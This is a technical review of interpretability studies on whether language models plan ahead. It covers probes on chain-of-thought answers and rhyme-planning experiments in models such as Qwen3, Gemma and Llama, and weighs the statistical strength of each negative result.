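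If the probe comes close to 78.8%, it can read an answer that the model has, so its lower score at the start of a chain would suggest that the model hasn't computed one yet. If it falls equally short in both modes, the probe is probably the cause. Testing the probe only on the last layer at the last token before the answer would be too easy, since the model's output there is the answer, so the comparison has to include earlier tokens and middle layers.

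In *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025), a linear probe could not recover the answer from the early layers of a transformer trained to answer without a chain of thought. The probe's accuracy rose through the middle layers and peaked near the output. Xu and colleagues base most of their analysis on the layer three-quarters of the way through each model, which might come before probe accuracy peaks when the model answers directly.

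### A probe that reads many tokens

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested an attention probe on DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, using 528 MMLU questions. The probe learns how much weight to give each token, then predicts the final answer from a weighted average of the activations at all tokens up to a chosen point. Averaged over all points in the response, it scored 88.0%, while a linear probe on one token at a time scored 31.9%. Chance was about 28%.

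The gap between the attention probe's 88% and the linear probe's 32% is weaker evidence against null results from single tokens than it first appears, because it mixes the benefit of pooling with possible training failures. The linear probe did only slightly better than chance even near the end of the chain, when the model has usually all but given its answer, so it failed a positive control that the probe on Parity passed. Boppana and colleagues trained it with the settings that had worked best for the attention probe, which itself scored 25.5% when the learning rate was a hundred times lower. On a 14-billion-parameter model, attention probes decoded the answer early at a few layers and failed at most of the others, which Boppana and colleagues suspect was due to unstable training rather than a real difference between layers. Adding the pooling step to the 256-unit probe would be a fairer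 test.

The control for the attention probe's capacity is also weak. The probe scored 28.2% when trained on random labels, but no probe can predict random labels for unseen questions better than chance, so this score doesn't show how much of the task the probe could solve by itself. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks avoid this problem because each word keeps its random tag in new sentences.

Boppana and colleagues got stronger evidence without a probe, by cutting the chain off at various points and making the model answer immediately. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 usually gave its eventual answer even when they cut the chain near the start. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, early answers matched the final ones much less often, and agreement improved gradually as the chain went on. When the probe and the forced answer disagreed early in an MMLU chain, the forced answer more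 often matched the model's final choice.

So even a pooled probe missed information that the model could use. Xu and colleagues' early probe scores may have fallen below direct answering for the same reason, although a forced answer also has an advantage because the model does some more computation after the cut.

### Answers readable before the chain begins

Probing a single token can be enough for some questions. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, probed five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters at the last token before the chain of thought. They subtracted the average activations for questions the model eventually answered "no" from the average for those it answered "yes", and scored new questions by how closely their activations pointed in the resulting direction. They defined the classes by the meaning of the answer, not its letter,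 which avoids the difficulty with option D.

With 500 training questions per task, the AUROC was at least 0.988 for every model on spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour, 0.81 to 0.96 on sports questions, and 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction. Cox and colleagues point out that a chain of thought also improves accuracy most on logical deduction, which fits the idea that models work out those answers during the chain.

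Gemma 2 9B complicates this. On logical deduction, it gained the most from its chain, going from 65.4% to 89.6%, yet it also had the highest early AUROC, 0.878. If the probe's scores follow two equal bell curves, that AUROC corresponds to predicting about 80% of the final answers. The direct answers can have matched the final ones at most 75.8% of the time, because the two accuracies differ by 24.2 points. The early activations may therefore have predicted the final answer better than the model's direct answer did. A bias towards "yes" or "no" in the direct answers could explain this, since it would lower their accuracy without affecting the AUROC. Either way, direct accuracy isn't a reliable measure of how much a probe should find.

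A probe can also predict an answer that the model has not yet committed to. Cox and colleagues found that pushing the activations along the probe's direction often reversed the answer, and did so more than equally large pushes in unrelated directions. But they pushed at every token after the prompt, so the result shows that the direction matters during the chain, not that the activations before the chain had settled the answer. On the anachronisms task, where the probes were nearly perfect, replacing the chain with a misleading one changed, in every model, more than half of the correct answers tested.

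### Where the findings conflict

The three groups largely agree about problems that need several steps. Early signals are absent on Parity and Cycle, weaker on logical deduction, and weaker on GPQA-Diamond than on MMLU. The groups also agree that knowledge questions produce early signals, but differ on how strong those signals are.

The results on MMLU are roughly comparable across the two studies' thresholds. Xu and colleagues stopped a chain at a threshold that corresponds to a probability of roughly 91% to 94% for the leading answer. Qwen3-32B reached it within five tokens on 12.4% of questions, and the in-domain model on 30.4%. Boppana and colleagues required the probe to give one answer at least 90% from the first step to the last, which is stricter in most respects, yet 215 of 522 chains (41%) met that condition. Pooling may account for much of the difference. Model size may too, because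 the attention probe's average accuracy rose from 55% on a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 88% on the full DeepSeek-R1. The evidence for "vague gist" comes from models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, so it would be unwise to apply the phrase to large models.

Other findings that appear to conflict concern different variables. Dong and colleagues found that early activations predict the number of reasoning steps, but this could be true even if the model doesn't yet represent its answer. Similarly, a probe could predict success because the model represents a question as familiar and easy, without representing what it will reply. Xu and colleagues predicted whether final answers would be correct, using the five points in each chain where their probe was most confident. The average AUROC was 0.69, against 0.60 for the best of three standard confidence measures. Those points were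 mostly near the end of the chain, so the result provides little evidence about early planning.

### The seven requirements

The parity result comes closer to meeting the seven requirements than the results for later tokens or chain length do.

1. The variable and the probe family are clear.
2. Training data may be short where it matters most. The in-domain model's training set kept 10% of the tokens in each chain, so the token after the second-last digit appears in only about 400 of 4,000 problems. By the mean-difference formula, with 3,584 activations, a signal peculiar to that token that allowed 69% accuracy would give a linear probe about 53%. If the model had held the answer in the same form throughout the chain, each problem would have supplied many useful tokens and the shortage would be much less serious.
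3. The test set has up to 500 separate problems, each contributing one score at a given digit, so clustering is not a concern here.
4. The search covers every layer at the start of the chain less fully than it might, since the published plots show selected layers. The digit-by-digit analysis uses one layer per model. Xu and colleagues chose it after seeing that scores were highest between the middle and the end, and don't say that they used separate data for the choice. The tasks with early signals probably drove that pattern, and the best layer for Parity could be another one.
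5. There is no control task, untrained network or input-only probe. For Parity this hardly matters, because a score of 0.51 has not beaten even guessing. It matters a great deal for later tokens and chain length, where the scores are above chance and the dispute is over what they mean.
6. The late success is a real positive control, but for a strong signal, because the model has just written the final count. Nobody planted a weaker one to find the detection limit.
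7. There are no confidence intervals. If the 0.51 were an accuracy on 500 problems, its one-sided 95% upper limit would be about 55%. That would support the claim that this probe, at this layer, gains less than 5 points over guessing with one digit to go. It would not support the claim that the model has no plan for its chain of thought.

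## Negative results about rhyme and ordinary text

A rhyming couplet is a convenient test of lookahead because the first line limits which word can end the second, and the model has to write several other words before that one. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a language model could choose "rabbit" at once and write a line that leads up to it, or it could write the line without planning its ending and choose a rhyme only when it reaches the last word.

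Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku selects a rhyming word before writing the line that ends with it. At the newline token that ends the first line, they found features (patterns of activation that researchers can label with a meaning) for "rabbit" and "habit". In a test on 25 poems, injecting the feature for a different word made the next line end in that word 70% of the time. Jacopin (2026) notes in *Planning or Improvisation?* that Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

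Several groups have since looked for the same behaviour in models with public weights, and their conclusions seem to conflict. In *Where's the Plan?*, Nicole Ma and Nick Rui report that only one of fourteen models uses the newline this way. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters pick a rhyme early but don't shape the line to fit it. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) call implicit planning a universal mechanism, present in models with 1 billion parameters or more.

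### Newline or last word

Ma and Rui used activation patching, the method that located the third move in Leela. They wrote pairs of first lines that differ only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They ran a model on the "fear" version, then inserted its activations at one token into a run on the "fright" version. If the second line then rhymes with "fear", the model uses that token to choose its rhyme. They tested five pairs, with 20 completions each. The table shows how often the rhyme switched when they replaced the activations in all layers at once.

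| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Changing the rhyme by patching activations at the last word is weak evidence of planning. In the early layers, those activations represent little more than the word itself, so replacing them is much like editing the prompt. The newline is the same token in both prompts, so a patch there can change the rhyme only if the model has already moved information about the rhyme to it. Gemma-3-27B does this at around layer 30, mostly through five attention heads. Patching only what those heads carry from the last word to the newline switched the rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% for patching the newline's whole state at the best single layer.

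The results from Maar and colleagues are largely consistent with this. They steered 23 models with 1B to 32B parameters between ten rhyme sounds. For each pair of sounds, they averaged a model's activations over 85 first lines ending in one sound, subtracted the average for the other, and added 1.5 times this difference vector at a single token. They tested each vector on 20 new lines, with 50 completions per line. Steering at the last word worked in every model, but steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui didn't test any Gemma 2 model.

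The two studies therefore differ mainly in what they call planning. Ma and Rui require the rhyme to have reached the newline, while Maar and colleagues also count a representation at the last word. A model would fail the first definition if it stored "rabbit" at the last word, even though it had already selected the rhyme. The steering test for the second could be passed by a model that stored only how the line ended and computed a rhyme when one was needed.

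A test at one token can also miss information that the model holds in two places. Maar and colleagues found that Gemma3 27B still rhymed well when they blocked it from reading either the last word of the first line or the newline while it wrote the second line, but it failed when they blocked both. Someone who had blocked only the newline might have concluded that this model doesn't use the newline.

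### What five pairs of prompts can exclude

Ma and Rui took precautions that patching studies often neglect. Because 20 completions of one prompt are not 20 independent tests, they calculated the confidence intervals for their layer-by-layer results by resampling whole prompt pairs. They also replaced the last word's activations with zeros, or with activations from an unrelated sentence about the weather. Neither replacement produced the target rhyme more than occasionally, so disrupting the activations doesn't by itself explain their positive results.

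But five pairs are too few for resampling to work well. In Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B, the newline patch never switched the rhyme at any layer, and the 95% interval runs from 0% to 0%, because resampling five zeros can only give zeros. If the newline matters for some couplets and not for others, five failures in a row are compatible with it mattering for up to 45% of couplets, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. Such a mix is plausible, since Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of Claude's poems.

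The evidence is better for Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Ma and Rui repeated the experiment on both models with ten rhyme schemes. They calculated the steering vectors from 100 prompts per scheme and tested each pair of schemes on 20 new prompts. Steering at the newline had no visible effect in either model, but in the middle layers of Gemma-3-27B it produced the new rhyme 85% to 95% of the time. This is good evidence that Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B seldom take the rhyme from the newline.

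Qwen3-0.6B differs in that it hardly responded to a patch at the last word either, probably because it seldom rhymes. Its result is therefore little evidence about whether models plan when they do rhyme.

### Do the earlier words prepare for the rhyme?

Hanna and Ameisen count a network as planning only if an early representation both causes the rhyme (forward planning) and shapes the words that lead up to it (backward planning). They mainly use transcoders, which are separate models trained to imitate one block of a network using many features, only a few of which are active at once.

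They had Qwen3-32B write 985 first lines on 43 topics, and smaller Qwen3 models completed the couplets. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time. For each model, they took 100 couplets that rhymed and traced which features led to the final word. In the larger models, features for the rhyme's sound are active at the end of the first line. These models then write most of the second line with little sign of planning. Near the end, other features indicate that the line is about to finish, and the models retrieve the sound from the first line.

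To test for forward planning, they suppressed the sound features at the end of the first line and strongly activated those from another couplet. The 8B and 14B models then ended the line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The test for backward planning used the lines written under this steering:

1. Delete the last word of the steered line and have the model, still steered, supply a new one.
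2. Do the same with the line the model had originally written.
3. Compare how often each line ends in the new rhyme.

If the model had prepared for the new rhyme, the steered line should have made that rhyme easier to reach. The rates were about the same, so Hanna and Ameisen infer that strong backward planning is absent.

Maar and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with a similar test. They also deleted the last word of the second line, but they removed the first line too, turned the steering off, and had the model guess the word from the rest of the second line. Every model guessed a word with the right rhyme sound more often than chance. The models guessed the new sound from lines written under steering about as often as they guessed the original sound from ordinary lines.

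Both studies include Qwen3 models of 8B and 14B, so their results conflict, though the difference between the tests may explain this. In Hanna and Ameisen's comparison, the model is still being steered towards the new rhyme when it picks the last word. Strong steering could produce that rhyme after almost any words, which would hide a difference between the two lines. When they turned the steering off, the model produced the original rhyme after only about 60% of the steered lines, compared with nearly all of the original ones. They caution that the figure for the original lines is inflated, because they had selected couplets in which the model rhymed successfully.

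The opposing test has a weakness too, because a steering vector carries meaning as well as sound. Lines that end in "night", "light" and "bright" tend to be about similar things. A vector made from them could make the new line about lamps or stars, so that "light" would be a natural ending even if the model had not planned a rhyme. When Maar and colleagues steered Gemma2 9B towards this sound, it wrote about soaring "bathed in golden light". Vectors made from words with similar meanings but different sounds would show how much of the effect comes from the topic.

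The tests also give little evidence of how early any preparation begins. They check whether the rest of the line suits a deleted word, and the last two or three words may be enough for that. Hanna and Ameisen found signs of such short-range planning in the larger models. For example, a feature for "night" could become active before the model wrote "in the night". They used such features to steer the models on neutral children's stories, but even with the 14B model, only about 10% of the outputs contained the word, made sense and had the preceding words changed to suit it.

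The two groups could therefore agree that some Qwen3 models prepare a short phrase and still disagree about whole lines. Running the test without the first line on Hanna and Ameisen's steered lines would help settle this, but it would need more couplets than they traced. If their comparison used the same 100 couplets per model, a difference had to be at least 11 to 17 points for them to have an 80% chance of detecting it, depending on how often the two lines gave different results. They report no upper bound on the effect, and they say the results for the 8B and 14B models lean towards backward planning.

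### The same tools on "a" and "an"

The negative result about couplets is more credible because Hanna and Ameisen used the same transcoders on the same models to find planning elsewhere. They gave the models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because "accountant" will follow it. Of the 458 items, 105 needed "an". The 14B model chose it more than 80% of the time in those cases, while the 0.6B and 1.7B models always wrote "a".

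They looked at the end of the prompt for features that represented the coming noun. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely in cases the model had got right. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in cases it had got wrong, including in the 4B and 8B models. Multiplying randomly chosen features didn't help. The effect was much weaker when they froze all the other features, so the planned noun influences the article largely through intermediate steps.

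This is a strong positive control, since it shows that the method can detect both that a model represents a future word and that this representation influences an earlier word. Its main limitation is that the planned noun is only two words away. A second experiment, on "is" and "are", had a similar result. A third, on the Spanish articles "el" and "la", mostly failed because the researchers found few features for the coming noun. They suspect that Qwen3's Spanish is too weak, but the transcoders could also have missed the features.

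The couplet experiment also selects its features by a different rule. A feature counts as a rhyme feature if the pieces of text that activate it most are short and mostly share a vowel or a final consonant. Hanna and Ameisen say that the rule has relatively high precision but only moderate recall, meaning that most of the features it selects are relevant but it misses many others that are. If the steering changes only part of the model's representation of the rhyme, the rest can still bias the line towards the original ending.

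The rule also excludes any feature that responds mainly to a single word, so the steering would not use a "rabbit" feature like Claude's. Hanna and Ameisen inspected the traced features by hand and searched separately for word features shortly before the rhyme. But the numerical test of backward planning concerns planned sounds, and a model could prepare a line for a particular word without preparing it for a sound.

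### Newline probes in smaller models

Ma and Rui also trained linear probes to predict the last word of the second line. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 1,200 couplets, and each model under study replaced the second line with its own. They trained the probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on 200. In the largest model of each family, probes at the last word of the first line and at the newline did far better than probes at the words of the second line.

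For the smaller models, Ma and Rui compared the probe at the newline with the probe at the next token, using the layer where the difference was greatest. The difference was clearly above zero in every Gemma-3 model, from 11 points at 1B to 38 at 27B. For Qwen3 and Llama-3 models of up to 8B, the 95% interval included zero. They infer that representations suitable for planning emerge with scale.

A difference of zero doesn't show that the rhyme is absent. Both probes could be right 60% of the time, or 5%. The model can use the previous line at the first token of the new line just as it can at the newline, so a model that kept the rhyme available at every token would also show no difference.

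The probes may also have been too poorly trained to detect much. Each probe scores every token in the model's vocabulary. For the smallest Llama-3 model, with 128,256 tokens and 2,048 activations, a probe has about 263 million weights. The researchers trained each one for ten passes through 1,000 examples in batches of 32, which is only about 310 updates. If "glow" never ends a line in the training set, the probe learns only to lower its score, and it will almost certainly be wrong whenever "glow" is the answer.

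Even words that appear in training are hard to learn from so few examples. Suppose two words each end ten of the training couplets, and an ideal linear probe could tell them apart 98% of the time. With 2,048 activations and 20 examples, the mean-difference formula predicts an accuracy of about 65%, and the real probe has to choose from a whole vocabulary, not just two words. A probe that predicted one of ten rhyme sounds instead would need about 20,000 weights. The probe that Xu and colleagues used on chains of thought reuses the model's output matrix, and on this model it would have only about a million weights to train.

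The training settings could explain part of the trend with scale. The optimiser, AdamW, changes each weight by an amount that depends mainly on the learning rate, which was the same for every model. Llama-3.1-70B has 8,192 activations per token, four times as many as the smallest Llama-3 model. If activations are similar in size, the same 310 updates can change the larger model's probe scores about four times as much. The larger model also has 80 layers instead of 16, so a large difference is more likely to appear at some layer by chance. Learning curves for each model would show whether the probes on the small models needed more training.

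The test set is another limitation. Ma and Rui didn't keep the item-by-item results, so their intervals treat the two probes as if they had been tested on different couplets. If each probe was right 30% of the time, the minimum detectable effect is about 11 points, the same as the gap in Gemma-3-1B. A Qwen or Llama model with an equally large gap could easily have produced a null result. If the results had been paired, and exactly one of the two probes was right on 10% of the couplets, the minimum would have been under 6 points.

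The probe at the last word of the first line is a useful positive control because it has the same target and the same amount of training data. Its success shows that the labels and the code were sound. But the paper's accuracy curves are for the largest model in each family, and the null results come from smaller ones. Curves for Qwen3-8B or Llama-3 8B would make those results much easier to interpret.

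### Eight tokens ahead in ordinary text

Ma and Rui repeated the probing on ordinary text to check that their couplet results reflected something special about rhyme. They had the three largest models continue 1,200 passages from the Pile, a large and varied collection of text, and used linear probes to predict the token that each model would write up to eight places later. A prediction counted as correct if the right token was among the probe's top five. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens it roughly matched a baseline that uses only token frequency.

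The test set's roughly 21,000 tokens come from 200 passages, and tokens from the same passage may be correlated. The paper describes the curves as essentially free of noise because that many tokens give a margin of only half a percentage point, but this margin assumes the tokens are independent. A correlation of 0.05, the modest value used earlier to illustrate the design effect, would raise the margin to about 1.2 points, and a correlation of 0.28 would raise it to 2.7 points. Resampling whole passages, as the researchers did with prompt pairs in the patching experiment, would give a more reliable margin.

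Even a correct margin would only measure how well the probes performed with the training they received. If the training passages were as long as the test passages, they contained about 105,000 tokens. For Qwen3-32B, that is less than one example per token in the 151,936-token vocabulary, and the probe has about 778 million weights. The number of updates is less of a concern here than for the couplets, because ten passes through that many tokens would allow about 33,000 updates.

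The probes may also have missed something they should have found. The Pile includes computer code, scientific papers and web pages, and the most common tokens in code differ from those in prose. A probe that could tell only whether a passage was code should therefore predict tokens better than the overall token frequencies do, even eight places ahead. A language model's activations almost certainly contain that information, whether or not the model plans. The gain might be too small to see in the plots if most of the passages were prose, but otherwise the null result suggests a problem with the probe.

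A simple check would be to train the same probe to identify the kind of text. A second baseline could count token frequencies separately for each kind. If the probe beat the overall frequencies but not this baseline, it would be using the passage's topic or format rather than a plan for particular words.

The newline probe predicts the last word of a couplet, about eight tokens later, far better than the ordinary-text probe predicts the eighth token. This difference could also arise without any plan in the model, because couplets tend to end in a limited set of words and the first line narrows the choice further. A fairer baseline would predict the final word from the first line's last word alone.

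Wu and colleagues' comparison of ordinary and myopic training is more direct evidence about ordinary text, because it measures how much a model gains from computing things in advance. They found little such computation in GPT-2, but GPT-2 is a small model.

### A single couplet in Gemma-2-2B

Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, which replied, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They searched its activations for a feature that promoted a word the model hadn't yet written. Suppressing the feature also had to remove that word and change at least two of the words leading up to it, including the next one. No feature met both conditions at any point in the line, and features for "habit" mattered only at the last step. They conclude that Gemma-2-2B improvises on a task for which Claude plans ahead.

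The study has a good positive control, because the same procedure finds planning in the same model when it writes code. Of 60 programming tasks that the model solved, the researchers classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. In one task, the model writes a comma because it is preparing to sort a list by its second column, which the code identifies with a later "1". Suppressing the feature for that "1" makes the model close the bracket instead.

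The procedure gave neither verdict for the other 36 tasks. It also examines only a selected group of features, which has to reproduce at least 60% of the model's original prediction. It would miss a plan carried by the remaining features.

The larger problem is that this negative claim is based on one couplet. If a model planned half of its couplets, testing only one would miss the planning half the time, even with a perfect method. Nainani and colleagues reasonably present improvisation as a working hypothesis, but in their summary they make the stronger claim that Gemma solves the task without planning.

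Jacopin tested the same model more broadly by replacing the newline's activations in every layer with those from a poem whose previous line ended in a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch. The unpatched model followed the original rhyme in 357 lines, so if the newline fully controlled the rhyme, the patch should have switched hundreds of lines to the new one.

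Jacopin reports that the design can detect a redirection rate as low as 1.4%. But the lines come from only seven combinations of prompts, so that figure doesn't cover variation between poems. Even if the newline had no effect in any of the seven, it could still matter for up to about 35% of poems. Jacopin describes planning at the newline as "not recovered" rather than refuted, which suits a result from one small model.

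An earlier study of Gemma-2-2B shows how a positive control can give false confidence. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) tried six methods that work directly on activations, and none could redirect a rhyme. The same kind of steering did change a factual answer from "Paris" to "Berlin", with a probability of 39%. Jacopin inferred that the model doesn't encode rhyme plans as directions in its activations. But Maar and colleagues redirected rhymes with simple difference vectors in every model they tested, including Gemma 2 models. A later correction limits Jacopin's claim to the six methods tried. The control showed that the steering worked for facts, but not that the chosen vectors, tokens and layers were right for rhymes.

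### The negative claims side by side

The next table applies the seven requirements to the main negative claims. The first three columns cover work by Ma and Rui, the fourth work by Hanna and Ameisen, and the last work by Nainani and colleagues. For experiments that intervene on a model instead of probing it, the first requirement applies to the intervention and the second to any features or vectors learned from data.

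| Requirement | No newline signal in smaller models | No signal eight tokens ahead | No use of the newline outside Gemma-3-27B | No strong backward planning in Qwen3 | No planning in Gemma-2-2B's couplet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named variable and method | Yes, but a gap between two tokens can hide a shared signal | Yes | Yes | Yes, for sounds but not single words | Yes |
| Training data | 1,000 couplets for a whole vocabulary | Under one example per vocabulary token for Qwen3-32B | None needed for patching | Transcoders already trained; moderate recall | Features already trained; part of the prediction omitted |
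| Independent test data | 200 couplets | 200 passages | 5 prompt pairs; many more for two large models | About 100 couplets per model | 1 couplet |
| Search | All layers, two tokens | All layers, up to eight tokens ahead | All layers, several tokens | Selected features at the end of the first line | Selected features before each word |
| Baselines | Probe at the next token | Token frequencies | Zeros and an unrelated sentence, at the last word only | The original line | None for the couplet |
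| Positive control | Last-word probe, shown for the largest models | Probes at shorter distances | The newline in Gemma-3-27B | "A" and "an" in the same models | Code in the same model |
| Upper bound | Interval shown, but a gap of 11 points could be missed | Half a point, which is too narrow | At most 21% at any one layer, from five pairs | None | None |
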